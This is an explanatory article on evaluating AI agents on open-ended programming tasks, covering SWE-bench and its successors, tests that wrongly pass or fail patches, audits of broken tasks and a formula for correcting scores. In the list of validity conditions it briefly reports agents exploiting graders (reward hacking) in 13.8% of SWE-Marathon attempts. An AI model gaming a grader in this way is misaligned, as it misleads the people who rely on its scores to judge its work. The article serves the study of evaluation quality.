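# Evaluating AI on open-ended tasks such as programming, and when the scores can be trusted

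## What is an evaluation of an open-ended task made of?

An evaluation is a procedure that gives an AI system tasks, grades the results and reports a score. A benchmark is a fixed, published set of tasks and graders for comparing systems. AI companies use benchmark scores to promote new models, and customers use them to decide which tools to buy, as Ganhotra notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). Safety decisions also depend on the scores. OpenAI tracks how well models program as part of the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

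A task is open-ended when the people who set it cannot list all the acceptable answers beforehand, because they do not know them all. If several programmers are asked to fix a bug, one might change a single line, another might rewrite the function, and a third might call a routine that already exists elsewhere in the program, and all of them may be right. A multiple-choice question is easier to grade because it has one right letter, and the grader only has to compare letters. Much of what people want from AI systems is open-ended.

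Comparing an answer with a known good one is a shortcut that can give misleading scores. Evaluations of code-writing models mostly relied on it until about 2021, often using BLEU, a formula from machine translation that measures how much the wording of two texts overlaps. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) computed BLEU scores for correct and incorrect programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. The two ranges of scores overlapped considerably, and incorrect programs often scored higher than programs that did exactly what the known solution did. Chen and colleagues argued for running the programs instead.

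### The oracle problem

When a program is tested, something must decide whether its output is correct. Software testers call this the oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. A tester who runs the function on 1900 and gets "false" can confirm the answer only if she already knows the rule about centuries. Leap years are easy to check, but for most real programs nobody has the correct outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

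Testers have long relied on partial checks, which catch some errors and miss others. An assertion states a condition that any output must meet, for example that every year reported as a leap year divides by 4. A metamorphic relation compares two related runs, for example by requiring a leap-year function to give the same answer for 1900 both times. In differential testing, the tester runs two programs that should agree and treats any disagreement as a possible bug. A faulty function that reported 1900 as a leap year would pass both the assertion and the repeated run.

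In an evaluation of AI, the grader serves as the oracle. The grader is whatever decides whether work passes or how good it is, whether that is tests, a person or another model. It commits a false rejection when it fails correct work and a false acceptance when it passes incorrect work. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend a verdict. That might be a written specification, a second program, the existing code, a person's criteria, or only what a model happened to learn in training. They present their ranking of these sources as a conceptual claim, without measured error rates to support it. The question is still useful for programming benchmarks, where the answer is usually a test that a developer wrote for one particular change.

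### The parts in order

Terminal-Bench, a current benchmark in which the AI system works at a computer's command line, illustrates most of the parts of an open-ended evaluation. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as a folder containing an instruction, an environment, a set of tests and a worked solution. Running the evaluation also requires a model, software that connects the model to the machine, and a rule for turning passes and fails into a number.

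The task statement is the text that the system receives, and its wording can change scores a lot. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, which presents a programming benchmark of the same name, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of the problem, a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions that the tests would call. When they gave only the description, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%. They say the scores fell because the models, with more freedom, wrote valid solutions that the tests wrongly rejected. That probably explains much of the drop, but the requirements also leave a model less to work out for itself, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

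The environment is the computer, files, installed software and network access that the system or the tests use. Makers usually pack it into a container, a sealed bundle of software that they can start afresh for every attempt. For SWE-bench Pro, engineers built the containers by hand, ran the tests on the known solution several times and dropped every task whose tests did not pass consistently. An environment also has to stop unchecked programs from doing harm outside it. Chen and colleagues could not be sure what Codex's programs would do, so they ran them behind a firewall that blocked nearly all network connections.

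A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that gives it tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit, which was 50 turns in the tests by Deng and colleagues. Those tests used a scaffold called SWE-agent. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes SWE-agent as having a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, an editor that checks for errors and a tool for searching a directory.

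An agent consists of a model and a scaffold. Headlines tend to name only the model, but the score depends on both, which is why the research group Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of model and agent software. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) instead runs every model in the same plain scaffold. This seems fairer, but Brand and Denain observe that developers tune their models to some scaffolds more than to others.

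In programming, the grader is usually a set of tests hidden from the agent. These small programs run the finished software and check what it does. Task makers can check the grader by running it on the reference solution, a known solution that comes with the task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) released a task only if its reference solution scored 1.0 and the untouched code scored 0. Nearly half of the tasks also come with control solutions, some lazy or adversarial, which the grader must classify correctly.

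The last part is the scoring rule. The simplest rule is the share of tasks solved. For example, in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, for a score of 58.33%. Other rules average several runs or give partial credit. Pigott does both, using weighted criteria and some must-pass conditions for faults that a project's maintainers would never accept. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 67.3% on his benchmark therefore does not mean that it finished 67.3% of the tasks.

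### One SWE-bench task from start to finish

SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for many later evaluations. It is built from data on GitHub, a website where many software projects keep their code. A project's files and their history make up its repository. Users report bugs or request features in messages called issues. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change that the project's maintainers may accept.

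For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and threw out every case in which the software would not install or no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. For grading, each pull request's changes to test files became the hidden tests, and its other changes became the reference solution.

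One of these tasks, scikit-learn-13328, comes from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had reported that one of its routines, HuberRegressor, crashed when the input consisted of true/false values. The user expected the routine to convert them to numbers, as a similar routine already did. Jimenez and colleagues restored the repository to its state before the fix and gave the issue to Claude 2, an Anthropic model of that year. They pasted the code that needed changing into the model's input and asked for a patch, a short text that lists which lines to remove and add. They did not use an agent, which today would search the repository for itself. Claude 2 wrote a small new function that converts true/false values to numbers and called it from the routine. The human developers had made a smaller change, passing an extra setting to a check that the routine already ran.

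The grading is automatic. A script restores the old repository, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the script tries to repair its formatting, and if that fails too the score is zero. The script then compares the results with two lists:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. They show whether the patch resolves the issue. In this task there was one.
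- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after. They show whether the patch has broken something that used to work. Here there were nine.

Claude 2's patch passed all ten tests, so the task counted as resolved, even though the patch differs from the reference solution and Jimenez and colleagues considered it clumsier.

Another task shows what the second list is for. The astronomy library Astropy could read a certain kind of data file only if the commands in it were uppercase, and a user wanted it to accept lowercase too. Claude 2 changed the uppercase letters in the search pattern to lowercase. Uppercase commands then no longer matched, and the patch failed existing tests as well as the new one.

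A patch gets credit only if it passes every test. When Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 of Claude 2's patches by outcome, 110 had passed. Another 26 fixed the issue but broke something else, and 35 passed only some of the new tests. Both groups scored zero, as did the 471 patches that left the issue untouched and the 436 that did damage without passing any new test. The all-or-nothing rule is harsh but clear. A greater weakness is that the median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so whether the issue counts as resolved typically depends on a single test by someone who had one particular fix in mind.

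### From HumanEval to Terminal-Bench

Before SWE-bench, the usual benchmark was HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues published in 2021. It has 164 hand-written problems, each requiring one short Python function, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. It helped make running code, rather than comparing text, the standard way to grade it. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt. SWE-bench then introduced tasks from real projects, which average 438,000 lines of code. Claude 2 resolved only 1.96% of these tasks when a simple search program selected the relevant files for it.

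For SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks, three engineers to a task, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. Its score became the one companies quoted when they launched a model. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and OpenAI abandoned the benchmark after an audit found faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

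SWE-bench Pro, from September 2025, added larger changes and private tasks. Its average reference solution alters 107 lines in four files, against 33 lines in fewer than two files for SWE-bench. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public and 276 come from the closed code of startups. The other 858 are a held-out set, which the makers keep from developers and out of training data so that they can test models on unseen tasks. The benchmark still became outdated faster than its predecessor. Top scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, is the OpenAI audit that found those broken tasks. OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the benchmark, in a statement quoted in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*,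 and this time named no successor.

HumanEval and the three versions of SWE-bench are therefore outdated. They are worth knowing because their method is still used, but at the end of 2026 you can learn little about a model from a high score on any of them.

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. Its 89 tasks include compiling software, training models and configuring systems, and the agent must work out the steps itself. Newer benchmarks have introduced longer tasks and tasks written by experts. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20 tasks, but agents used an average of 27.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, and in June the leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, from November, practising engineers wrote 100 requests for changes to 87 projects. The median request is 148 words long and the median reference solution changes 471 lines, so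 the agent must decide a lot for itself. Pigott withholds 76 of the tasks.

### Validity and reliability

Two concepts from measurement theory help in judging these scores. Validity is how well a score measures what people say it measures. Reliability is how consistent the score is across repeated measurements.

A driving test that consists of parking in an empty car park is reliable, because a candidate who passes on Monday will almost certainly pass on Tuesday. But it is poor evidence that she can drive through a city at rush hour, so it lacks validity for that purpose. Moving the test to the city centre makes it more valid but less reliable, because the result then depends partly on that day's traffic.

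Brand and Denain found that nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from one project, the web framework Django, and that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the benchmark's tasks in under an hour. Even a perfectly repeatable score on it could therefore be weak evidence of how well an AI can design a new system.

A score means what it seems to mean only if several separate conditions hold, and meeting one well does not make up for meeting another poorly.

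- The grader must be correct, which is to say that it passes work that does the task and fails work that does not.
- The tasks must resemble the work about which someone wants to draw a conclusion.
- There must be enough attempts, because an agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Pigott ran every model five times, and on 80 of his 100 tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs. It also matters what the score counts: Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one try per problem and 70.2% when any of 100 tries could succeed.
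- Conditions must be stable. Some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python, whatever the patch, as OpenAI found.
- The model must not have met the tasks or their solutions in training. The usual name for such exposure is contamination.
- The agent must do the task and not exploit the grading, a practice known as reward hacking. In *SWE-Marathon*, agents tried something of the sort in 13.8% of attempts.
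- Whoever publishes the score must report fully. Ganhotra would accept no leaderboard without an audit trail, by which he means the results of audits, the unstated requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

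## Can automated tests tell correct programs from incorrect ones?

Hidden tests run a program on a limited set of inputs, and in benchmarks built from GitHub, developers usually wrote them to check one particular fix. The tests can fail a correct program that differs from that fix in unimportant ways, or pass an incorrect one that only breaks on inputs they don't cover. Both errors are common in the best-known programming benchmarks. Because false rejections lower a score and false acceptances raise it, the errors can offset each other, and a score can look about right even when many of the verdicts are wrong.

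### Tests that fail correct programs

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used the term "narrow" for tests that enforce implementation details the task leaves open. One example comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes and includes a tool for drawing diagrams of a project's classes. A user filed an issue because the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes that specify what kind of data a variable holds. Pylint's developers fixed this and wrote a helper function called `get_annotation` as part of the fix. Their new tests import the function by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with another name, the test file crashes with an import error before any test runs.

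Tests can also check for behaviour that the task never mentions. OpenAI calls such tests wide. Its example involves `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that solves equations in modular arithmetic. A developer's pull request fixed three issues with this function, and its tests cover all three. The benchmark's task description includes only the last issue, a missing root at zero. Models often added the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the two issues that the description omitted.

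Aggarwal and Hu (2026) describe a subtler case in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, a Django task about a date-selection form that crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The issue requires a fix for the crash but doesn't specify what the form should return instead. The hidden test accepts only the text "0-0-0", so a programmer who reasonably returned the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

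False rejections are harder to prove than false acceptances. A single input on which a program goes wrong is enough to show that the tests should not have passed it. But when a program fails the tests, the fault might lie in the program or in the tests, and someone has to compare the program with a loosely worded request to find out which.

### Tests that pass incorrect programs

An incorrect program can pass all of its tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the classic example, a HumanEval problem in which the program must return the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python data type that does not preserve order. It passed all of HumanEval's tests for the problem but failed when Liu and colleagues tested it with 6, 8, 1 as both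 lists.

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to find such inputs automatically. ChatGPT read each reference solution and proposed difficult inputs, and a program then made many small variations on them, for example by adding one to a number or removing an item from a list. The reference solution supplied the expected outputs. This gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models that had trailed ChatGPT moved ahead of it. The researchers also found mistakes in some of HumanEval's reference solutions, which is a problem for any method that takes its expected outputs from them.

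*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) later did similar work on SWE-bench, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write extra tests and reviewing the cases in which an accepted patch and the reference solution gave different results. It found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests, and 92 of the 584 accepted patches for those tasks were wrong. It also found similar faults in SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks from the original benchmark. One Lite task required a charting library to handle missing data when fitting a curve. In the original test, both columns of data were missing the same points. An IBM agent's patch removed the gaps from each column separately, so it passed that test but stopped with an error when only one column had a gap.

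Yu and colleagues also found that SWE-bench's scripts, which read the test results from a printed log, misread the name of a test when its entry ran over two lines. A corrected script changed the recorded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed more wrong patches. An audit of a grader should therefore cover the script that reads the results as well as the tests.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request and ignores the rest of the project's tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the tests on the accepted patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the reference solution passed. This fault is easy to fix because the tests already exist.

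They then had a model write new tests to expose differences in behavior between each accepted patch and the reference solution, and it succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. These patches were not necessarily wrong, because two correct programs can behave differently. They examined 77 of them by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, but could not settle the other 51. Extrapolating from the 22, they estimated that 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, which would have inflated the agents' scores by a little over six points.

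Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a much higher estimate in *SWE-ABS*. They had a model write patches that were wrong but still passed the tests, and then write new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from 30 leading agents (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell to fifth. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

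Some of the new tests were too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 whose new tests required details peculiar to the reference solution, and corrected those tests by hand. If those 53 tasks keep their original tests instead, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683 and the average loss per agent falls from 14.6 points to 11.2.

Even the example Yu and colleagues use to introduce the problem is open to argument. A Django issue asked for a new way of passing a database password to another program. The reference solution first converts the password to text. Another 25 patches did not, and would fail if someone had set the password as a number. Yu and colleagues count those patches as wrong. But the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so one could also call the new test wide in OpenAI's sense. When a request is vague, people can disagree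 about whether a test is a necessary check or an unstated requirement, and more testing won't settle the disagreement.

### How many tasks are faulty?

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's February audit, which found faults in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined. OpenAI chose those tasks because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found narrow tests in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, wide tests in 18.8% and other faults in 5.1%. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

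The 16% is a minimum, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Those tasks probably have fewer overly strict tests, because o3 passed them consistently, but they could easily have weak tests that accept incorrect programs. The audit was unlikely to find many weak tests, because it covered tasks that o3 did not pass consistently, and a model will seldom keep failing a task whose tests accept bad work.

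For the July audit, OpenAI screened all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two reviews of the flagged tasks followed:

- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to its repository. They ran tests and studied how models had failed. A researcher then made the final judgment, which came to 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
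- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The two reviews agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent, because both started from the same 286 tasks. Nobody reviewed the other 445 in the same way. The engineers also knew that the filter had flagged every task they reviewed, which may have made them more likely to find fault. The reviews differed most over weak tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

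A year earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated for Epoch AI that only 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. If the same share of all 85 tasks is invalid, about 6% of the benchmark is flawed. The estimate rises to 10% if that rate also holds for tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved. It excludes any flaws in tasks that most of the systems could solve.

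On the hard tasks they inspected, Brand and Denain found a fault rate of 35%, against OpenAI's 59%. This gap is much smaller than the one between the headline figures. Some of it may come from differences in reviewing, since OpenAI had at least six engineers review each task. Brand and Denain are unlikely to have been too lenient, because they counted doubtful cases as invalid to get an upper bound.

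An auditor who looks only at the hardest tasks will find several times as many faults as one who picks tasks at random. Aggarwal and Hu had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the description and hidden tests of every task and decide whether the tests would fail some reasonable, correct fix. They counted a task as overly strict only if both models flagged it. On 206 tasks whose status was known from earlier evidence, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public part of SWE-bench Pro. Among the Verified tasks, it flagged 85% of those that none of the top 30 submissions had solved and 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions had solved.

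Aggarwal and Hu then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. Of these, 61% now passed, though some may be wrong because loosening a test can let incorrect patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports the figure that seems hardest to reconcile with all this. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues (3.7%).

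METR counted wrong verdicts, while the audits counted faulty tasks. A faulty task doesn't always produce a wrong verdict, because a patch that fails an unfair test can also be bad. The maintainers were also deciding whether to merge a patch, and one that fixes the bug clumsily may not meet that standard. Finally, 27 issues is a very small sample, so even with only one wrong rejection, the true rate could be nearly one in five.

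### How grader errors change a score

Suppose an agent does a share *p* of the tasks correctly. Let *a* be the share of correct work that the grader accepts, and *b* the share of incorrect work that it accepts. Then:

observed score = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

If a grader accepts 90% of correct work and 15% of incorrect work, an agent that truly solves 60% of the tasks gets 54 points for correct work (60 × 0.90) and 6 points for incorrect work (40 × 0.15). Its score of 60% is accurate only because the grader's errors, which affect 12% of the tasks, cancel out. An agent that truly solves 80% gets 72 points for correct work and 3 for incorrect work, so it scores 75%. The grader thus reduces the 20-point gap between the two agents to 15 points. In general, it multiplies every gap by the difference between its two acceptance rates, here 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. Even a perfect agent would score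 only 90%.

These rates are close to what some of the studies imply for SWE-bench Verified. The three agents that Wang and colleagues examined scored 58% on average. If 11% of their accepted patches and all of their rejected patches were wrong, the tests accepted about 13% of the incorrect work. Aggarwal and Hu's regrading gives an estimate of *a*. The top 30 submissions passed about 373 tasks each on average, and would have passed about 44 more with the looser tests. If all of those patches were correct, the original tests accepted about 89% of the correct work.

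Yu and colleagues' results suggest a much higher *b*, the share of wrong patches that the tests accept. For the agent whose score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, the stronger tests imply that 37.8% of its attempts were wrong. The original tests had accepted 16.6 of those 37.8 percentage points, so *b* is about 44%. The paper's 19.8% figure should not be used in the formula, because it is the share of accepted patches that were wrong. Much of the difference from Wang and colleagues' result probably comes from how hard each team searched for errors and how strictly it read the issues.

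The formula also helps to explain METR's low figure. With *a* at 90% and *b* at 15%, consider an agent that truly solves 30% of the tasks. The grader wrongly fails 3% of its attempts and rightly fails 59.5%, so about one failure in 21 is the grader's mistake. For an agent that solves 80%, the figures are 8% and 17%, and almost one failure in three is the grader's mistake. The grader is the same in both cases, but the better agent has fewer real failures. False rejections therefore become more important as agents improve. METR used patches from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, some of them far weaker than the agents at the top of the later leaderboards.

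Anyone who knows both rates can turn the formula round and correct a score:

*p* = (observed score − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

For the agent that scored 75%, this gives (0.75 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.80, its true rate. To estimate *a* and *b*, a benchmark's makers need experts to review random samples of both accepted and rejected work. Most audits have reviewed only rejected work, which leaves *b* unknown.

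At high scores, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the rates. If *a* is uncertain by five points either way, the same score of 75% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 75% (if *a* is 95%) to 86% (if *a* is 85%). Dividing by *a* − *b* also magnifies any random error in the score, here by a third. If the result is above 100%, at least one of the rates must be wrong for that agent, or random error has raised the score.

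A deeper problem is that the formula assumes the same *a* and *b* for every agent. If that were true, better tests would change the scores but not the order of the agents. In the work of Yu and colleagues, all 30 agents changed places. Small differences and chance could explain many of these moves, but a fall from first to fifth suggests that weak tests miss some agents' mistakes more often than others'. In that case, applying the same correction to every agent cannot repair the ranking, and somebody has to regrade the work.

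### What can a score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro mean?

A score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro is possible even if about 30% of its public tasks are broken, because agents can pass some broken tasks. If the tests are weak, an incomplete fix may pass. If they are too strict, an agent can sometimes pass by following the project's conventions, guessing correctly, or remembering the developers' fix from its training. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 31% of the top submissions solved each task that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as overly strict, compared with 88% for the other tasks.

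If the model passed every sound task, it must also have passed 34% of the broken ones to score 80.3%. If it passed every broken task, it passed only 72% of the sound ones. Judging from the score alone, its pass rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. Two models that score 78% and 81% could easily be in the opposite order on the sound tasks.

The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months is more robust, because broken tasks cannot explain all of it. Even if models had gone from failing every broken task to passing every one, that would account for 30 of the 57 points. The other 27 would have to come from the sound tasks, so the pass rate on those rose by at least 39 points. Broken tasks do, however, make it hard to say how much higher scores can go.

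"Sound" here means only that OpenAI's audit found no serious fault, and the audit may have missed many weak tests. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, and the average score on those tasks fell by 16.5 points. According to the conference slides, the new tests rejected a previously accepted patch on 64.7% of the sampled tasks, whereas OpenAI's engineers had named weak tests as the main problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark. Some of the new tests may be too strict, as some were on SWE-bench Verified, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

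### Better tests and their limits

The simplest way to measure a set of tests is coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during testing. If a line never runs, the tests cannot detect a mistake in it. But a line can run and produce a wrong result that no test checks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gives an example from Paperless-ngx, a document manager. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote tests for a function that processes email, using a mailbox whose messages the program had already seen. The correct result in that case is 0, with no change to the mailbox, so the tests still passed when the benchmark's makers replaced the whole function with an instruction to return 0.

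Replacing the function in this way is a form of mutation testing, in which the tester makes many faulty versions of a program, called mutants, and counts how many the tests catch. The usual mutant, as Liu and colleagues describe it, contains one small planted bug, such as "less than" changed to "less than or equal to". Mutation testing is a more demanding measure than coverage. When Yu and colleagues had a model write extra tests without further guidance, the tests exposed bad patches on 190 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Directing the model to lines that no test had reached raised the number to 198, and directing it to mutants that the tests had missed raised the number to 251.

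Mutation testing needs someone to decide whether each mutant is really wrong, because some changes leave the program correct. Yu and colleagues left this to a vote among three models. Mutation testing also doesn't prevent tests from rejecting correct programs. A test that accepts only "0-0-0" from the Django date form will score very well because it catches every mutant that returns something else, but it will also fail correct programs that return something else. And models are still poor at writing tests without a person's help. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote tests for 165 applications from a written specification. The best agent's tests caught just over half of the mutants, even though the agents' own versions of the software passed most of the reference tests. Giving the agents a working copy of the application did not help, so the difficulty seems to be choosing what to test.

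To check whether tests are too strict, evaluators can run them on several correct solutions written by people who have not seen the original fix. The original fix cannot reveal the problem, because the developers wrote the tests to fit it. But a few extra solutions may not reveal it either. If the tests wrongly fail 20% of correct solutions, three independent solutions will all pass about half the time, and ten will all pass about 11% of the time.

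Independence is also hard to get. Programmers who know a project tend to choose the same names and messages, and models trained on similar code may do so even more. Aggarwal and Hu collected 94 Verified tasks that looked sound because human reviewers had found no fault in the tests and nearly all the top agents had passed with differing patches. Their two judges still flagged four of these tasks. In each, the tests required a choice that the description had left open, such as an exact error message, and the agents had mostly happened to make that choice.

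Benchmark makers can avoid rejecting some correct programs by stating everything the tests require, as SWE-bench Pro does with its lists of requirements and function names, but this makes the task less open. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* compares one SWE-bench Pro description, which has 6,008 characters and about 39 names from the code, with a 639-character version written like a message to a colleague. The shorter version includes no names from the code and is closer to what people actually type.

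Another solution is to test only what a user of the program could observe. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation. The agent must write a new program that behaves the same way, in any programming language and with any internal design. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. To make the hidden tests, another agent ran the original program on many inputs and recorded its output and the files it created. The tests cannot depend on a function's name, because they check only the new program's behavior. The agent can run the original program to find out what the right output is.

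Yang and colleagues also checked for weak tests by running the tests against a dummy program that does nothing useful. Without quality checks, the dummy program passed an average of 18.5% of the tests. Automatic checks for weak tests reduced that to 3.7%, and the researchers deleted the tests that the dummy program still passed. In a sample of 100 projects, the remaining tests covered an average of 79.7% of the program's lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. This comparison slightly favours the new tests. In 12 projects whose developers maintain tests of the whole program's behaviour, the new tests covered slightly less than the developers' tests, 62% compared with 66%.

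In May 2026, none of nine models fully reproduced any of the 200 programs. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. The median task has 770 tests and the agent must pass all of them, so a single faulty test can turn a complete success into a failure. The company Vetto audited the released benchmark and produced *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 tasks that adds checks for unfair and duplicate tests. Duplicates distort partial scores because an agent gets credit for the same behaviour several times.

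ProgramBench relies on a finished program as its oracle, the source of the right answers. This limits its use, because most requests to programmers are for something that no program does yet. Any bugs in the original program also count as correct behavior. Yang and colleagues point out that their tests ignore speed and memory, so a program could pass them all and still be far too slow to use.

In Senior SWE-Bench, Snorkel AI tries to keep requests short while allowing different designs. A "validation agent" does part of the grading. It follows instructions that experts prepared for the task and writes behavioural tests to suit each submission. If a function is named `fetch_book` in one submission and `get_metadata` in another, the validation agent can call each by its name and check that both find the right book. Snorkel AI counts a submission as a basic solution only if it passes these tests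 and a fixed set that the makers wrote beforehand. GPT-5.4 produced a basic solution in 41.1% of its runs.

This directly addresses the pylint problem, but it brings back a grader that can make mistakes. Two submissions to the same task may face tests of different difficulty. The validation agent may also adapt too far and accept a design that misses the point of the request, or overlook the one input that would have exposed a bug, as the agents in TestSuiteBench did with nearly half the mutants. As with any other grader, its makers can find out how often this happens by having experts review both the work it accepts and the work it rejects.

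## How is work graded when no test can decide it?

Tests work by running a program, so they can't grade a legal memo, a nursing plan or a research paper. Two good answers to the same task may also have little in common. Someone has to read the work and judge it, unless the task was to improve something evaluators can measure.

### Expert grading

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, uses 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and property. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and the work a professional produced in response. To grade a model, another expert in the same occupation reads the request and files, ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explains the ranking. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats or matches the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1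 had the highest score in 2025, with 47.6% on the 220 public tasks.

Experts can often say which of two reports is better even when they can't say whether one deserves six or seven out of ten. But when a model's work is compared with a professional's, the model's win rate depends on how good the professional's version was, and it doesn't show how much worse the model's work was when it lost. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were in the worst category, which covers things like a wrong diagnosis and could matter more to a hospital than the win rate.

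Hiding which model wrote each answer is also hard, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Appearance affects grades too. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when its prompt included instructions to check its layout and avoid excess words. Some of that gain was deserved, because over half of its PDFs had previously contained stray black squares.

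Research is harder to grade, because few people can tell whether a result is correct, new and worth having. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used reviewers who had already worked on the same question. They found two teams with unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each team's research question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model's data has changed since its training. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and web access. The teams then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

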